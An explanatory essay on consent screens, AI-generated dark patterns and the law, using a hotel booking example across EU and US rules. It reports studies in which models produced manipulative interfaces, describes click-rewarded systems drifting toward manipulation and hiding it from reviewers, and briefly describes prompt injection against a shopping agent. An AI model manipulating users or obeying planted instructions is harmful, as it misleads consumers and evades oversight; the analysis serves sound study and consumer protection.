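People see so many consent screens that letting software handle them is tempting. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a version of this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Under its Article 88b, people could have set their choices once in the browser, and websites would have had to respect the browser's signal. Large browser makers would have had to offer such signals after four years, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

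Privacy and consumer groups like the idea of these signals. The privacy group noyb argues that without them Europeans will keep wasting billions of clicks a year on banners. In *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) counted the signals among the few parts of the package that would simplify anything for consumers.

Vrecar gives the main legal objection to going further and letting an AI decide. Article 4(11) requires an indication of the person's own wishes, and a decision handed to an AI is neither informed nor unambiguous on the person's part. Vrecar would let AI explain a privacy policy but not answer for the user. iubenda's *Browser-level consent signals* raises the more practical difficulty that consent under the GDPR relates to particular purposes and organisations, which is hard to express in one standard signal. iubenda sells consent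 tools, so it has a stake in the outcome.

Media companies also object on commercial grounds. Bertelsmann's *Digital Omnibus* warns that the rules would threaten the funding of digital media and strengthen gatekeepers, the large companies that control access to users.

The legal objection is much weaker for refusals. The four conditions apply only to consent, so a refusal doesn't have to be informed or specific. Software could therefore refuse every request for consent without raising the problem that worries Vrecar. California has taken this approach in its Opt Me Out Act, which requires major browsers to offer a built-in opt-out signal by 1 January 2027.

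Giving consent through software is harder, but sometimes possible. If someone sets their browser to tell one named company that it may use their data for one named purpose, the software only delivers a decision the person has already made. noyb argues that the Commission's proposal allowed for this, according to CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners in Digital Omnibus*. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a coalition of 19 groups asked for signals that bind each organisation for each purpose. An AI may correctly predict from a person's habits that they would agree, but its prediction isn't the person's own act, so it is hard to see how the prediction could satisfy Article 4(11).

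How well consent software protects its users depends on who makes it, even if the software can only refuse. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, expect cheap AI agents to reject privacy terms that their users dislike. They worry that companies that want user data will produce more lenient agents, and that app stores will rank these above stricter ones. They also point out that people may accept a small discount for data worth far more to the company.

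There is little evidence yet on how people would use central settings. Vrecar describes a student project that tested a browser-based design with ten people, eight of whom preferred it to ordinary cookie banners. All ten were men aged 18 to 30, and half had a background in computer science, so Vrecar plans a follow-up study.

### Where the European proposals stand

The Council, which represents the EU's member states, has rejected the browser signal. Its negotiating position of 21 October 2026 deletes Article 88b (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The rules on cookies would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, and six purposes would need no consent, including security and a site's own anonymous visitor statistics. For other purposes, sites would have to let users refuse with one click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least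 four months after a refusal.

None of this is law. The European Parliament has not adopted a position and could still try to restore the signal. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, and Germany wanted a wait of three months instead of four. Even after final agreement, the Council's version would give member states 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law.

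An assistant that rewords its requests each time could easily break the four-month rule. If a guest refuses in March to let it read their browsing data "for partner offers", it might ask again in April "for tailored travel ideas", which may well be the same purpose. The hotel would have to record each refusal by purpose and check that record before the assistant asks again.

The Council's text would also confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. A hotel might cite this to justify a personalised request for consent. But Cornelißen notes that a company would still have to weigh people's interests against its own, and that people could still object, so searching a guest's past trips for the best sales pitch would remain hard to defend.

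### The travel-history request

The hotel's original request fails all four of the GDPR's conditions because the guest can't refuse it separately, the one "Yes" is mainly about a room, and the grey text doesn't name the partners. Some obvious repairs would fail too. The table gives predictions for a guest in the EU. In it, "full details" means the facts the EDPB requires plus the name of every partner.

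| Version of the request | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate box, already ticked | Fails | The guest may have ignored it, as in *Planet49* |
| Empty box: "Share my travel history with partners" | Fails | It names no partners and no purpose |
| Empty box with full details, but the guest can't book without ticking it | Fails | The booking doesn't need the sharing |
| Full details, with buttons "Share" and "Tell me more" | Probably fails | Refusing takes longer than agreeing |
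| Full details after the booking is complete, with equal buttons "Share" and "Don't share" | Probably passes | The guest can refuse at no cost |

The last version could read: "May we give the dates and places of your past stays to Northline Airways, so it can email you flight offers? You can stop this at any time in your account." If three partners want the data for the same purpose, one question can name all three. If one of them also wants it for something else, the hotel needs to ask the guest a second question. The hotel should leave out any stay that reveals health or religion, which is simpler than asking for explicit consent to share it.

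The two buttons would also satisfy California's rule on equal choices. Far fewer guests will probably agree this way, because a guest who already has a room at $360 has little reason to press "Share".

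## Detecting manipulation that no person designed

A hotel that scores its AI on how many guests press "Share" may end up with screens that make refusing harder, even if nobody at the hotel wanted them.

Older definitions of dark patterns exclude manipulation that no person designed. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) defined dark patterns partly as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users". Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, adapted the idea to language models and dropped the requirement of intent. They argue that it is hard to tell whether a model's manipulative behaviour was designed or emerged in training, so it makes more sense to look at the effect on users.

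### Where the manipulation comes from

Imitation is one possible source of this manipulation. Language models learn to write web pages partly from existing pages, many of which are manipulative. Shi and colleagues report that Di Geronimo and colleagues found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of popular mobile apps, with an average of seven per app. A model that writes a typical membership offer may therefore include the tricks common in such offers.

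The deployer's instructions are another source of manipulation. Given a harmless-sounding instruction such as "Increase membership sign-ups", a human designer would probably assume some limits that it doesn't mention. A model may instead adjust the size of the small print to get more sign-ups.

The third source is tuning on results. A business shows guests several versions of a screen, counts the acceptances and then uses the most accepted versions more often. It can do this by retraining the model or by having a simpler program pick among the model's screens. A manager who looks at the sales figures every Monday and keeps the best-selling prompt is doing the same thing by hand. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had this risk in mind when it warned about agents that optimise for conversion.

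Incentives also explain much of the manipulation that people design. In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief that predates the EU proposal of that name, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on users' engagement. If they are right, replacing human designers with AI won't reduce manipulation much while the business still rewards the same results.

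### A system rewarded for clicks

Suppose the hotel tests two screens for its $360 room with the membership. The clear one states in large type that the membership costs $14.99 a month after 30 days. The vague one reads "Book for $360?" and puts the monthly price in small grey text. The hotel shows each screen to 1,000 guests, with these invented results:

| | Clear screen | Vague screen |
|---|---|---|
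| Guests who press "Yes" | 220 | 300 |
| Those who know about the monthly charge | 209 | 60 |
| Those who don't know | 11 | 240 |

A system that earns one point per click gets 220 points from the clear screen and 300 from the vague one, so it chooses the vague one. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the system earned points only for clicks by guests who knew about the charge, it would get 209 points from the clear screen and 60 from the vague one, so it would choose the clear one.

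The hotel can't directly observe what guests know, so it might subtract points for complaints instead. If 30 percent of the guests who didn't know about the charge later complain, the vague screen produces 72 complaints and the clear one about three. The clear screen scores higher if the penalty for each complaint is worth more than about 1.2 clicks. But if only 5 percent complain, the penalty has to be worth about seven clicks. A penalty for complaints therefore works worst against the charges that guests are least likely to notice.

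The change can also be gradual. If the system makes ten small adjustments, each raising acceptance by 3 percent of its previous level, acceptance goes from 22 percent to about 29.6 percent. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before might never see a change large enough to object to.

Personalisation makes the problem harder to detect. A system with data about each guest may learn that careful readers respond better to the clear screen, and show the vague one to everybody else. The vague screen would then seldom reach the people most likely to notice the manipulation, including the hotel's own reviewers.

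### How well dark patterns work on people

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered American adults a data protection plan that was free at first and then cost a monthly fee. When people could simply accept or decline, about 11 percent accepted. A mild set of dark patterns, such as marking acceptance as "recommended", raised this to about 26 percent. An aggressive set, which made people go through several more screens before they could refuse, raised it to about 42 percent.

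The mild version more than doubled acceptance without making many people angry, whereas the aggressive version caused a backlash. People often didn't notice the mild version, and less educated participants were more susceptible to it. A system that gains points for clicks and loses them for complaints would therefore tend towards mild manipulation.

A second experiment tested individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked particularly well, whereas messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance. The finding on hidden information is worrying for generated screens, because a model can easily leave something out by mistake.

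The participants were members of an online survey panel and never paid for the plan. People may be more careful when they are really paying, or less careful when they are tired and need a room. The researchers also wrote the manipulative screens themselves, so the experiments measure how well such screens work but not how often an AI would produce them.

### How often models produce them

In 2024, Krauß and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to build a product overview or a checkout page for an invented shop. The participants then asked for changes that would serve a business goal, such as selling more. Each of the 20 pages contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT gave no warning about any of them. Few of the participants saw a moral problem with their pages.

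The study was small and used one model. Since everyone had a business goal, it also couldn't show how much the goal mattered. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, separated the two. They had four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) write 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a shopping cart or a membership form. Each model wrote each part six times under three sets of instructions, which made 1,080 components in all:

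- The baseline instructions did not mention anyone's interests.
- The business version added nine goals, such as maximising sales and minimising abandoned carts.
- The user version added seven principles of good design, such as clear feedback and consistency.

Interaction designers then checked every component against a published classification of dark patterns, and counted a pattern only if at least two of them found it. Of all the components, 55.8 percent contained at least one dark pattern. The rate was 52.5 percent with the baseline instructions and 68.3 percent with the business goals. With the design principles it was 46.7 percent, which was not significantly different from the baseline statistically.

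A model produced dark patterns even without a sales target, but a sales target made them noticeably more common. None of the nine business goals mentioned deceiving anyone, and a hotel could easily put most of them in its own prompt.

Membership screens had some of the highest rates. The reviewers found dark patterns in 95.8 percent of the sign-up forms and 81.9 percent of the cancellation pages, compared with 5.6 percent of the search panels. Some cancellation pages offered only a "Pause Membership" option, so a customer could not cancel. In about 30 components, the model wrote a pop-up with no way to close it or undo a choice.

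These percentages do not measure how many screens were unlawful. About a fifth of the individual patterns the reviewers recorded were colours used to encourage action, such as a bright red button. Few courts would call a red button deceptive, and Amazon had expert evidence that shoppers understand an orange one. Many of the forms that hid information lacked a privacy notice, which a complete website might have displayed elsewhere. The reviewers also relied partly on the models' explanations of their designs, so some components counted as deceptive because of what the model wrote about them rather than how they looked.

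It is also unclear how much of this is imitation. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may favour attention-grabbing layouts because these are common in their training data. Social pressure, including urgency messages, made up only 14 percent of the dark patterns in the generated components, compared with 91 percent in an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues. This difference looks like only weak evidence against simple copying, because the earlier survey searched mainly for text and would have missed most manipulation by colour and size.

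### Whether better instructions help

Chen and colleagues also tested three prompts meant to reduce the problem, using two of the models and six of the components. With the baseline prompt, 54.2 percent of this smaller set had dark patterns. A one-line instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative design lowered the rate to 48.6 percent, and a list of six things not to do lowered it to 45.8 percent. The best prompt listed twelve human values, including informed consent and autonomy, and still left dark patterns in 38.9 percent of the components.

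With only 72 components per prompt, the differences were not statistically significant. The results also differed by model. With the values prompt, Gemini's deceptive components fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. A hotel that switches models therefore can't assume the same prompt will still work.

Asking a model to repair a finished page isn't reliable either. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, researchers told GPT-4o to make page elements less manipulative. It removed possible dark patterns in 45 percent of cases and sometimes added new ones.

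Newer models have replaced all of these and may do better or worse. The experiments also didn't test the most important situation, in which a model writes a consent screen for a particular customer in the middle of a purchase. The models wrote sample pages for shops, and no customer saw them. We know that models from 2025 often produced designs that experts objected to, and that similar designs by humans change what people accept. But nobody in these studies measured how many people a generated screen misled into a real payment.

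### Manipulation in a conversation

A chat can mislead people without layout tricks. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. The manipulative replies included exaggerated agreement, biased framing and intrusions on privacy.

Participants easily recognised replies that broke strong social norms, such as a chatbot that pretended to have professional authority. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which seemed like normal chatbot behaviour. They were especially likely to miss these if they were concentrating on a task or trusted the AI more than themselves. Some people noticed the manipulation and preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

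Hotel guests would probably notice less than these participants did, because they would see one reply without a neutral version beside it and would be concentrating on finding a room. We can't tell how much less from this study, because it had few participants, used prepared scenarios and involved no purchases.

The finding that some people like being manipulated also means that satisfaction scores are a poor way for deployers to detect manipulation. If an assistant tells a guest "You clearly have great taste, and members get the best rooms", the guest may give the chat five stars and still not know about the $14.99. Using these scores as a reward could make the problem worse.

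### Laws that look at the effect

Under most of the general laws on manipulation, lack of intent is not a defence for a deployer whose AI misleads people.

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh the injury. Neither test requires intent. A small loss can count as substantial if enough people suffer it, so $124.89 over the first year may qualify when thousands of guests pay it.

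The hotel could argue that guests would have avoided the charge by reading the grey text. Its own test results would weaken that argument, because 240 of the 300 guests who accepted on the vague screen didn't know about the charge.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The act's preamble covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect". But the article applies only to online platforms, so it would cover Booking.com and not a hotel's own booking page. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so it doesn't apply to most consent screens.

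That directive dates from 2005 and applies to the hotel. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. The basic test does not require proof that the trader intended this. The UK has a similar law.

Purpose matters more under the EU's AI Act. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

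Under the preamble, neither the provider nor the deployer has to intend the harm, which weakens any argument a deployer might make that nothing its model does is "purposeful". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data. The hotel's better defence is that an unwanted $14.99 a month is hardly "significant harm". The ban is more likely to matter for an AI that talks someone into a ruinous loan.

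Intent can still affect the size of a penalty, and knowledge can matter as well, as it does under California's privacy rules.

### Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would introduce a broader ban. It would repeal the 2005 directive and move its main rules into a regulation, which would apply directly throughout the EU and replace 27 national versions. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation. Articles 26 and 27 would cover software that makes contracts for consumers.

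The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Either institution could change the text.

Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to that of the Digital Services Act, but this ban would cover every trader with an online interface. It would not require intent. A hotel that lets an AI compose its screens could dispute that it "designed" a particular screen, but it would have more trouble denying that it operated the interface.

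Article 10(2) refers to a list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that a listed design had affected anyone's decision. In Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the count is 62 banned practices, ten of them dark patterns. They include:

- false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*;
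- fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*;
- presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making a highlighted option look like the only one, according to Dolejš.

An AI could produce any of these by copying ordinary travel websites. If the hotel's assistant writes "Only 2 rooms left!" when 40 are free, the hotel would break the rule even if the guest never read the message. Software can catch this false claim by checking it against the room database, and it can find a pre-ticked box even more easily. It would be much harder for software to decide whether "No thanks, I'll pay full price" presents refusal as the wrong choice.

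The Commission could add to the list without a new law, which would help it respond to tricks that AI systems discover. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over how far the Commission may extend outright bans by itself. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but would extend it from the digital part of the list to the whole list.

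Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, welcomes the list because regulators would no longer need a complex legal assessment for each familiar trick. She mainly criticises other parts of the proposal for leaving too much to users. For addictive features such as autoplay, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. She worries that they might cite the switch as a defence against manipulation claims, and wants the law to rule that out. The same issue arises with consent screens, since if the hotel added a "Show full costs" button to its vague screen, guests who didn't press it would still be misled.

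She also finds the overlap between Article 10 and the Digital Services Act unclear. A platform such as Booking.com could come under both, with different authorities enforcing them.

Commentators disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerable consumers. Sibony and colleagues approve of it recognising that personal circumstances, not only age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But under the proposal, the circumstances have to be grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour. A traveller looking for a room at midnight after a cancelled flight is an easy target, but probably wouldn't meet the proposed standard.

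The proposal would separately restrict some kinds of personalisation, including profiling-based advertising to minors. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the relevant article does not include that ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Article 10 would therefore have to cover most cases in which an AI adjusts its pitch to a tired or worried adult.

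### Undoing a contract that already exists

A regulator can fine the hotel without helping a particular guest. If the guest noticed the terms and clearly agreed to them, there is a contract, and the guest needs a legal ground for undoing it. American law has three that fit a manipulative screen: misrepresentation, undue influence and unconscionability.

Misrepresentation is usually the guest's best ground for canceling. Suppose the assistant writes "Don't worry, the membership is free", and the guest joins because of that. Under the general American rule, a guest who was justified in relying on a false statement can cancel the contract if the statement was either fraudulent or material, meaning that it was likely to persuade a reasonable person. A material statement is enough even if it was an innocent mistake, so the guest doesn't have to show that anyone at the hotel, or the AI, meant to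 deceive. A half-truth can also count, such as "free" without "for 30 days". The hotel would reply that the guest wasn't justified in relying on the chat, because the correct price was on the same screen.

English law also allows a person to cancel a contract after an innocent misrepresentation, although a court may award damages instead. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement led to the contract can owe damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. A hotel that let an AI write the statement and never read it would probably find that hard to prove.

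Undue influence is narrower. It covers unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the other person, or whom that person trusts to look after their interests, typically a carer, relative or adviser. A booking assistant that a guest has used for three minutes is very unlikely to qualify. A companion app that a lonely person has talked to every day for a year would be a stronger case, particularly if it recommended its own company's subscription. Courts have not settled whether to treat trust in software like trust in a person.

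A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract or clause. American courts usually look for unfairness in both how the contract was made and what it says, and in California more of one can make up for less of the other. A manipulative screen helps to prove that the contract was made unfairly, but $14.99 a month for a hotel membership isn't a shocking price. The doctrine therefore offers little help to someone who was tricked into an ordinary deal, though the guest would have a better chance against a one-sided arbitration clause.

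An arbitration clause can also determine who hears the argument. The US Supreme Court held in *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006) that a challenge to the validity of a whole contract goes to the arbitrator, while a court can hear a challenge to the arbitration clause itself. An arbitrator will probably decide a guest's claim that the assistant lied about the membership, but a court usually decides a claim that the guest never agreed to anything. A guest who can make both claims therefore has a good reason to start with the claim that they never agreed.

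In the EU, consumers harmed by an unfair commercial practice have had a right to remedies since 2022, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The details depend on national law. A breach of the Digital Fairness Act's new duties would automatically count as unfair, so the same remedies would apply.

### Testing for manipulation

All of this happens after the harm has occurred, but a deployer can look for manipulation earlier with a fairly ordinary experiment, provided it measures more than clicks.

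To detect manipulation in booking screens composed by AI, a hotel first has people write a comparison screen that states every cost in plain type and makes the buttons for accepting and refusing equally prominent. No screen is perfectly neutral, since something has to come first, but this one is a reasonable standard. The hotel then randomly assigns guests to see either this screen or whatever the AI composes. Random assignment matters because guests who book at midnight may differ from those who book at noon.

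If more guests accept on the generated screens, the cause may be manipulation or a better explanation, so the hotel has to find out what guests understood. Straight after the click, and before any charge, it can ask, "What will the membership cost you in the third month?" A guest who answers wrongly should get the right figure and a chance to cancel. Asking before the click would spoil the test, because the question would alert guests to the charge.

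Regret takes longer to measure. The hotel can count cancellations and refund requests after the first $14.99 charge, but some guests won't have noticed the charge, so it also needs to ask a sample of members whether they would make the same choice again.

The three measurements have to be read together:

| Acceptance, compared with the neutral screen | Understanding | Regret | Likely explanation |
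|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same or better | Same or lower | The AI explained the offer well |
| Higher | Worse | Usually higher | Guests missed something important |
| Higher | Same | Higher | The screen put pressure on guests, perhaps through guilt or false urgency |
| Same | Worse | Any | The screen is confusing, even if the hotel gains nothing from it |

The hotel should count results per 1,000 guests who saw each screen, not only as a share of those who accepted. In the earlier example, 11 people who saw the clear screen accepted without knowing about the charge, compared with 240 who saw the vague one. That comparison is much more informative than the acceptance rates.

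For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in understanding from 80 to 70 percent, the hotel needs answers from about 290 guests who accepted on each type of screen. If 22 percent of guests accept, it has to show each type to about 1,320 guests.

The hotel also has to look for differences between groups, since Luguri and Strahilevitz found that mild dark patterns worked better on less educated people. It could compare guests by age, language, type of phone and whether they use a screen reader, as long as it can lawfully use that information. Small groups are hard to test because they require so many guests overall. If 5 percent of guests have an old phone, the hotel would need to show each type of screen to more than 26,000 guests to get 290 acceptances from that group. It could instead pay people with old phones to take part in a test, though they may behave differently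 when they aren't spending their own money.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the hotel compares 20 groups using the usual 5 percent threshold, and the comparisons are independent, it has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one difference due only to chance. It should repeat the test on any group that looks worse off before drawing a conclusion.

AI-generated screens are harder to test than ordinary websites because each guest may see a different one. Suppose 5 percent of the screens mislead everyone who sees them and the rest mislead nobody. Average understanding falls by only five percentage points, which the test above would probably miss. The hotel should therefore also group the screens by features, such as whether the monthly price is near the button or whether the button mentions the membership, and compare understanding between the groups. The screen records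 already contain the information it needs.

Asking a model to explain its screens can help identify which ones a person should review. Chen and colleagues asked each model why it had chosen its colours and layout, what would make the component appear and what users could do with it. Some answers revealed problems that weren't visible on the page, such as a sign-up form that would block customers until they registered. But a model's explanation may be inaccurate, so reviewers shouldn't approve a screen that guests misunderstand just because the explanation sounds innocent.

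The hotel has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the reward. A system that keeps learning from clicks needs continuous testing, with a small share of guests always getting the neutral screen. The hotel should also decide before testing how large a fall in understanding would make it withdraw the AI's screens, because that decision gets harder once a manager has seen sign-ups rise from 220 to 300.

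## When the user's own agent asks for approval

So far, the AI that writes the consent screen has mostly worked for the hotel. Now suppose the guest skips the hotel's chat and tells another company's shopping agent, "Book me a room for Friday, under $400." The agent finds the hotel's offer, reads all the terms, writes a summary and shows it to the guest above an "Approve" button. If the guest presses the button, the agent completes the booking.

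The guest gives two consents with that one press, permitting the agent to act and accepting the hotel's contract through it. The guest gives that permission based on a summary the hotel never sees, without seeing the hotel's terms, which govern the contract. If the summary is wrong, the agent has made a different deal from the one the guest approved.

The American test for notice fits this situation badly. It asks whether a reasonable person would have noticed the terms, but pale grey type makes no difference to software that reads the page's code. The hotel could argue that even its worst screen gave perfect notice because the agent read every word. That argument works only if the guest is treated as knowing what the agent read. The law usually treats a human agent's knowledge as the knowledge of the person they act for, but whether this extends to software is unsettled.

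### Authority, and why software isn't quite an agent

An agent can bind the principal (the person they act for) to a contract if they have either actual or apparent authority. An agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to make the contract. An agent has apparent authority if the other side reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the agent may make it. For example, suppose a client privately tells a travel agent to spend no more than $400 on a room, but leads the hotel to think the agent may choose freely. The agent can still bind the client to a $450 room.

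Software isn't an agent in this full sense, because it can't agree to act for a principal, owe them loyalty or be sued for overstepping. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

American courts can reach much the same result on other grounds. UETA already lets a program form a contract for the person using it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order Amazon had won against a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, reports that the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems. The court was ruling on a computer-access statute and a preliminary record, so its decision doesn't settle who is party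 to a contract.

The two approaches differ most when the agent does something the guest didn't authorise. Agency law gives the guest a defence, because an agent's unauthorised act doesn't bind the principal unless it looked authorised. If the agent is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so the guest is in roughly the position of someone who pressed the wrong button and must rely on the law of mistake, which protects them less. A court may well borrow the idea of authority anyway, since it is a sensible way to ask what the guest permitted and what the hotel could reasonably believe. The predictions below assume that it does.

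### The summary is accurate

Suppose the agent writes: "Room for Friday, $360. The price includes a hotel membership, free for 30 days, then $14.99 a month until you cancel. Disputes go to arbitration." The guest presses "Approve".

In the United States, the guest has probably accepted the room, the membership and the arbitration clause. The hotel may even be better off than with guests who use its own chat, because the agent's summary has made up for the grey text. But ROSCA still requires the hotel to disclose the material terms before it obtains the guest's card details. If the agent sends those details with its first request, the hotel has them before it has disclosed anything.

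Few summaries will mention every term. If this one had left out arbitration, the hotel would argue that permission to book a room includes permission to accept the usual conditions. Courts in several American states have rejected a similar argument from nursing homes, holding that a relative with authority to make medical decisions for a resident couldn't also sign away the resident's right to go to court. A guest could likewise argue that permission to book a room doesn't include permission to give up a court hearing.

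In Europe, the order button remains a problem even when the summary is accurate. The consumer has to acknowledge explicitly that the order involves paying. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026) that it is unclear whether an agent can do this for the consumer or whether a person still has to confirm. He points out that agents which order through a protocol such as UCP never encounter a button. The hotel would be safest if the button in the agent's app read "Order with obligation to pay", but another company controls that app.

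The guest has little claim against the agent's provider, since the summary showed what they were buying. The claim is stronger if the agent passed over a better room because this hotel had paid for the recommendation.

### The summary omits the membership

Now the agent writes only "Room for Friday, $360", and the guest approves. The agent then accepts the hotel's full offer, membership included.

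The booking for the room probably still binds the guest. The membership is harder for the hotel to enforce, because the guest approved only the room, so the agent had no actual authority to join. The hotel would have to rely on apparent authority, and could point out that the guest gave the agent a card and sent it to deal with hotels. But the appearance of authority has to come from the guest's own conduct, so it isn't enough that the agent behaved as if it had permission. A hotel can reasonably assume that an agent sent to book a room may accept a cancellation policy, but it has less reason to assume that the agent may also start a monthly subscription.

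The guest has a second argument under ROSCA, which requires the consumer's express informed consent before any charge. A guest who has never heard of the membership has not given that consent in any ordinary sense. The hotel would reply that it disclosed everything to the software the guest had chosen, and a court might have some sympathy for that argument, particularly if the hotel's own page was clear.

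If the guest wants to reject the membership, they should do so soon after discovering it. Someone who learns what an agent has done and accepts the benefits can ratify the deal, which makes it binding. A guest who notices the $14.99 charge, keeps paying and uses the member discount on another stay has probably ratified the membership. Ratification also generally covers a whole transaction, so the hotel could argue that a guest who rejects the membership can't keep the $360 price. The guest might then have to pay back the $40 discount, but that is much less than the $164.89 the membership costs in its first year.

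The guest has a real claim against the agent's provider, because they relied on a summary that was a half-truth. In the United States they could allege breach of contract, negligent misrepresentation or a deceptive practice under state consumer law. The provider's terms may limit its liability or require arbitration, and few people would sue over $164.89 alone. In the UK, a guest who pays for the agent as a service can rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires the provider to use reasonable care and skill and doesn't let it exclude that duty.

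The hotel might also have caused the omission. Its page could contain text that a person can't see but an agent reads, such as an instruction to leave the membership out of summaries. Planting commands in material that an AI will process is called prompt injection. A hotel that did this could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the guest had agreed. Busch lists the lack of any EU rule protecting agents themselves from manipulation among the most urgent gaps, because the existing bans on dark patterns protect people. He notes that a guilt-inducing "No thanks" button probably doesn't sway agents, but there is little firm evidence yet on how they respond to persuasive design.

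### The agent accepts without asking

In the last version the guest sees no summary before the agent books. The result depends on what they had told it earlier.

Suppose the guest had told the agent, "Book anything under $400, you don't need to check with me." The agent then had actual authority to book the room, so the guest has to pay for it. Whether the guest also has to pay for the membership depends on what "under $400" meant. The charge on the day is $360, but eleven monthly membership payments bring the first-year total to $524.89. A human assistant with the same instruction would probably ask before signing the boss up to a subscription to save $40. That is a good reason to read the instruction as covering only the room, though the guest could have avoided the dispute by adding "and no subscriptions".

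If the guest had told the agent to ask every time, the agent had no actual authority for either the room or the membership. The hotel may still be able to enforce the booking, because a private limit on an agent's authority doesn't affect an outsider with no reason to know about it. The hotel's position is weaker if agents normally send proof of the user's approval with each order and this one sent none.

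This guest has the strongest claim against the provider, because the product did what the guest had told it not to do. If the hotel can keep the $360, the guest can try to recover it from the provider, along with any membership charges. Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how the user, the agent's provider and the seller should divide such losses. He also questions whether the rules on unauthorised payments are adequate here.

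### Mistakes between machines

A guest whose agent makes an absurd deal can't argue that it lacked authority if it stayed within its instructions. Suppose the guest set no price limit, the hotel's system listed the $360 room at $3,600 by mistake, and the agent booked it. The guest would have to argue mistake, and the best-known ruling on mistake in contracts made between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

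B2C2 traded through a program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had set the program to quote 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market price, whenever the exchange had too few orders to calculate a sensible price from. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no orders, just as Quoine's software was forcing some customers to buy ether. The software matched those customers with B2C2's offers, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

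Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken and B2C2 knew it. A mistake by one side usually matters only if the other side knew about it, and programs don't know anything. The majority therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had chosen the extreme price as a precaution and hadn't expected it to trap anyone, so he didn't have the necessary knowledge. The majority also held that the buyers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which isn't a mistake about a term of the contract.

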